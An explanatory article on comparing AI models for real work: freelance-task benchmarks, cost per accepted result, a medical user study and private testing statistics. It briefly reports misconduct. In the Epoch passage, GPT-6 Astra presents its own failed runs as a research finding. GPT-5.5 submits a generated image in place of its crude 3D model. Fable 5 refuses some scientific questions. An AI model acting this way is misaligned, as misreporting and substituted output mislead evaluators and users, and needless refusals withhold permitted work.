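### The Remote Labor Index

One of the three is the Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, two of HLE's makers, introduced in October 2025. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 240 freelance projects in 23 categories of work, such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Each project includes a brief, input files and the work a professional delivered. The median time the professionals took was 11.5 hours, and the median price was $200.

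Human evaluators compare the model's result with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. A model's score is the share of projects on which its result is at least as good as the professional's. The best score at launch was 2.5%.

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the mid-2026 scores below. Anthropic published the later scores in November 2026, when it announced Claude Fable 5.2.

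| Model | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | about 21% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

HLE scores would have ranked some of these models correctly, but would not have shown how far apart they were on the freelance projects. Fable 5 beat Opus 4.8 by about nine points on HLE and completed almost twice as many projects. Claude Opus 5.5 led GPT-6 Astra by four points on HLE-Diamond but did not lead it on the freelance projects.

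The mid-2026 tests also had a budget of $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the other two models, because Fable 5's tokens cost more. The two-point gap between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 is only about five projects, too few to show which model is better.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, singles out the Remote Labor Index as a large and important gain for Fable 5.2. But he notes that Opus 5.5 is still slightly ahead on AA-Briefcase and GDPval-AA, two other tests of professional work, and he prefers Opus 5.5 for editing. So a model can be twice as good as another on one practical test and slightly worse on a different one.

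### What a better score costs

The leading models' index scores are much closer together than their costs. The October figures below come from Artificial Analysis. The figures for Fable 5.2 are Artificial Analysis' November measurements, as reported in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026).

| Model | Index score | Cost per task | Cost of 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
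| GPT-6.1 Sol | 55 | $1.27 | $1,270 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57 | $6.24 | $6,240 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | $10.04 | $10,040 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 | $26.54 | $26,540 |

Claude Opus 5.5 scores three points higher than GPT-6.1 Sol but costs about eight times as much. Fable 5.2 took an average of 45 minutes per task, which is too slow when somebody is waiting for a reply.

The cheaper model isn't always the better bargain, because somebody usually has to check the work. If a user discards failed results and tries again, and each attempt has the same chance of success, the average cost is:

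cost per accepted result = (price of a run + cost of checking it) ÷ share of results accepted

If checking a result costs $15 and the user accepts 80% of Claude Opus 5.5's results, each accepted result costs $31.30. GPT-6.1 Sol would be cheaper if the user accepted more than 52% of its results. If checking were free, as it nearly is when a program can run the tests, Sol would be cheaper at any acceptance rate above about 10%. The model's price therefore matters most when checking costs little.

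A user can also combine models. O’Shei recommends calling the most expensive ones only when cheaper ones fail. If GPT-6.1 Sol solved 60% of tasks and the user sent the rest to Opus 5.5, the average price would be $1.27 + 0.4 × $10.04, or about $5.29 per task. This works only if the user can recognise Sol's failures.

### When people use the model

Users may also not benefit from a model's ability to answer correctly. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday medical problems and agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could be relevant.

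The researchers randomly assigned each participant to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, who could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of this group searched the web or went to sites they trusted. Participants chose a course of action and named the conditions behind their choice. The researchers collected 600 responses from each group and gave the scenarios to the models directly.

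| Result | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model named one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chose the best course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

Participants using the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, significantly less often than the control group. They chose the best course of action in fewer than 44.2% of cases, about as often as the control group.

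Participants often left out symptoms, and in 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the opening message was incomplete. Participants also failed to pick out the models' good suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, only 34% of which were relevant, and participants had to choose among them.

The researchers also tested the models on 236 related questions from MedQA, a benchmark of medical licensing questions, and found that the scores were largely uncorrelated with the participants' results. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario while its users scored below 20%. Tests with simulated patients in place of the participants didn't predict the results well either. The simulated patients found a relevant condition 60.7% of the time.

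The study is a limited guide to today's models because its data come from August to October 2024 and all three models it tested are now old. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but are unsure whether their users would do better too. The participants were also only imagining an illness. Still, a better exam score wouldn't by itself make people describe their symptoms more fully, so a developer of a medical assistant needs a trial with real users.

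Medical exam scores only weakly predicted clinical performance, even when the model was tested without a user. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (2025) took MedQA questions that a model had answered correctly and matched them with similar real patient cases. The model did only slightly better on these cases than on real cases in general. It should have done much better if the questions predicted clinical performance.

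### Testing models on one's own work

The most direct way to find the best model for a task is to try several on examples of it. Public scores can narrow the choice to perhaps three to five models. A user can drop models that are far behind on the most relevant test, too slow or too expensive, but a score difference within the margin of error is not a reason to drop one.

The tasks should come from the user's own past work, with routine and hard jobs in roughly the proportions in which they occur. Kryukov and Petrov (2026), one of two groups that have published tests of this kind, gave models 21 tasks in Ruby on Rails, a tool for building websites, and ran each task three times. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 both succeeded in 58 of 63 runs, but the full set cost $75 with Fable 5.1 and $120 with Opus 5. Fable 5.1 was also faster, with a median time of 5.4 minutes compared with 9.7 for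 Opus 5.

Epoch AI tested whether models could do its staff's work, using 11 tasks such as designing graphics and planning research (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the marking criteria on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). They tied even though GPT-6 Astra ranked higher on Epoch AI's general index at the time.

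This example also shows why the marking rule needs to be settled before anyone sees the results. Despite the score of 65%, Epoch AI would have rejected or revised the work on every task if an employee had submitted it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of its experimental runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a finding about the models it was studying. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that the newer models still didn't meet the employee standard. A user who needs work ready to send should count only acceptable results, while one who wants a first draft can give partial credit.

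The person marking shouldn't know which model produced which result. A language model can do the marking more cheaply, but a person needs to check a sample of its verdicts. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it to match human verdicts on older models. On two newer models, the judge accepted 2.3 and 2.9 times as many projects as people did, although it still ranked the models correctly. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom that came from an image generator, not from its crude 3D model. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this.

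Each model should run with the tools, effort setting, spending limit and safety filters it will have in use. Claude Fable 5 refuses some scientific questions, and Anthropic offers an option that passes them to an older model. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond with this option in a test by Vals AI. Counting the refusals as failures lowered the score to 55.56%, and Fable 5 fell from second place to 94th. A biologist who used it without the option would have had a much worse experience than they would expect from the 93.18% score.

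Finally, the user should compare the models task by task, using the paired formula for the standard error. Suppose model A alone succeeds on 14 of 100 tasks, model B alone succeeds on 6, and both succeed or both fail on the other 80. The table compares this result with one in which every number is doubled. The last column gives the probability that the tasks only one model succeeded on would split at least this unevenly, in either direction, if the models were equally good.

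| Tasks | Only A succeeds | Only B succeeds | A's lead | Standard error | 95% interval | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14 | 6 | 8 points | 4.4 points | −0.6 to 16.6 points | 12% |
| 200 | 28 | 12 | 8 points | 3.1 points | 1.9 to 14.1 points | 1.7% |

The lead is inconclusive with 100 tasks and fairly convincing with 200. If the models disagree on a fifth of tasks and the true gap is 8 points, a test needs about 240 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting it. For a 4-point gap, it needs about 970. With 20 tasks, only a very large difference can be statistically significant.

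An inconclusive result can still be enough to choose a model. If the two models cost the same and switching is easy, A is the better bet after 100 tasks because it won more often. If A costs eight times as much, the user may reasonably want stronger evidence before paying for it.

### When a private test costs too much

Running 200 tasks on both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol would cost about $2,300 at the prices above. Checking the 400 results at $15 each would add $6,000. If the test showed that Sol was good enough, the user would save $8.77 on each later task and recover the cost after about 940 tasks. The test is worthwhile for a company that runs thousands of tasks a month, but someone who runs 20 a month would need almost four years to recover the cost.

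The results also go out of date quickly. Claude Opus 5.5 led the Intelligence Index on 27 October 2026, but Fable 5.2 had overtaken it by 11 November. Artificial Analysis (2026) then reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had entered in second place. A user can run the same private tasks on each new model, but has to pay for the runs and marking each time.

Relying on public scores is sensible for occasional or low-stakes work. The leading models are all capable, so choosing the second or third best usually makes little difference, and a public test with hundreds of tasks may be more reliable than a private one with ten. Mowshowitz thinks that people who aren't working at a large scale are better off not having to think hard about the choice, and uses Opus 5.5 for most things.

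A user choosing a model for a particular task should look for a test that resembles the task, preferably one with private questions, and choose the cheaper or faster model when the scores are close. Trying the chosen model on five or ten ordinary tasks can reveal refusals, long delays or results in an unusable format, but it won't show whether the model is the best one.
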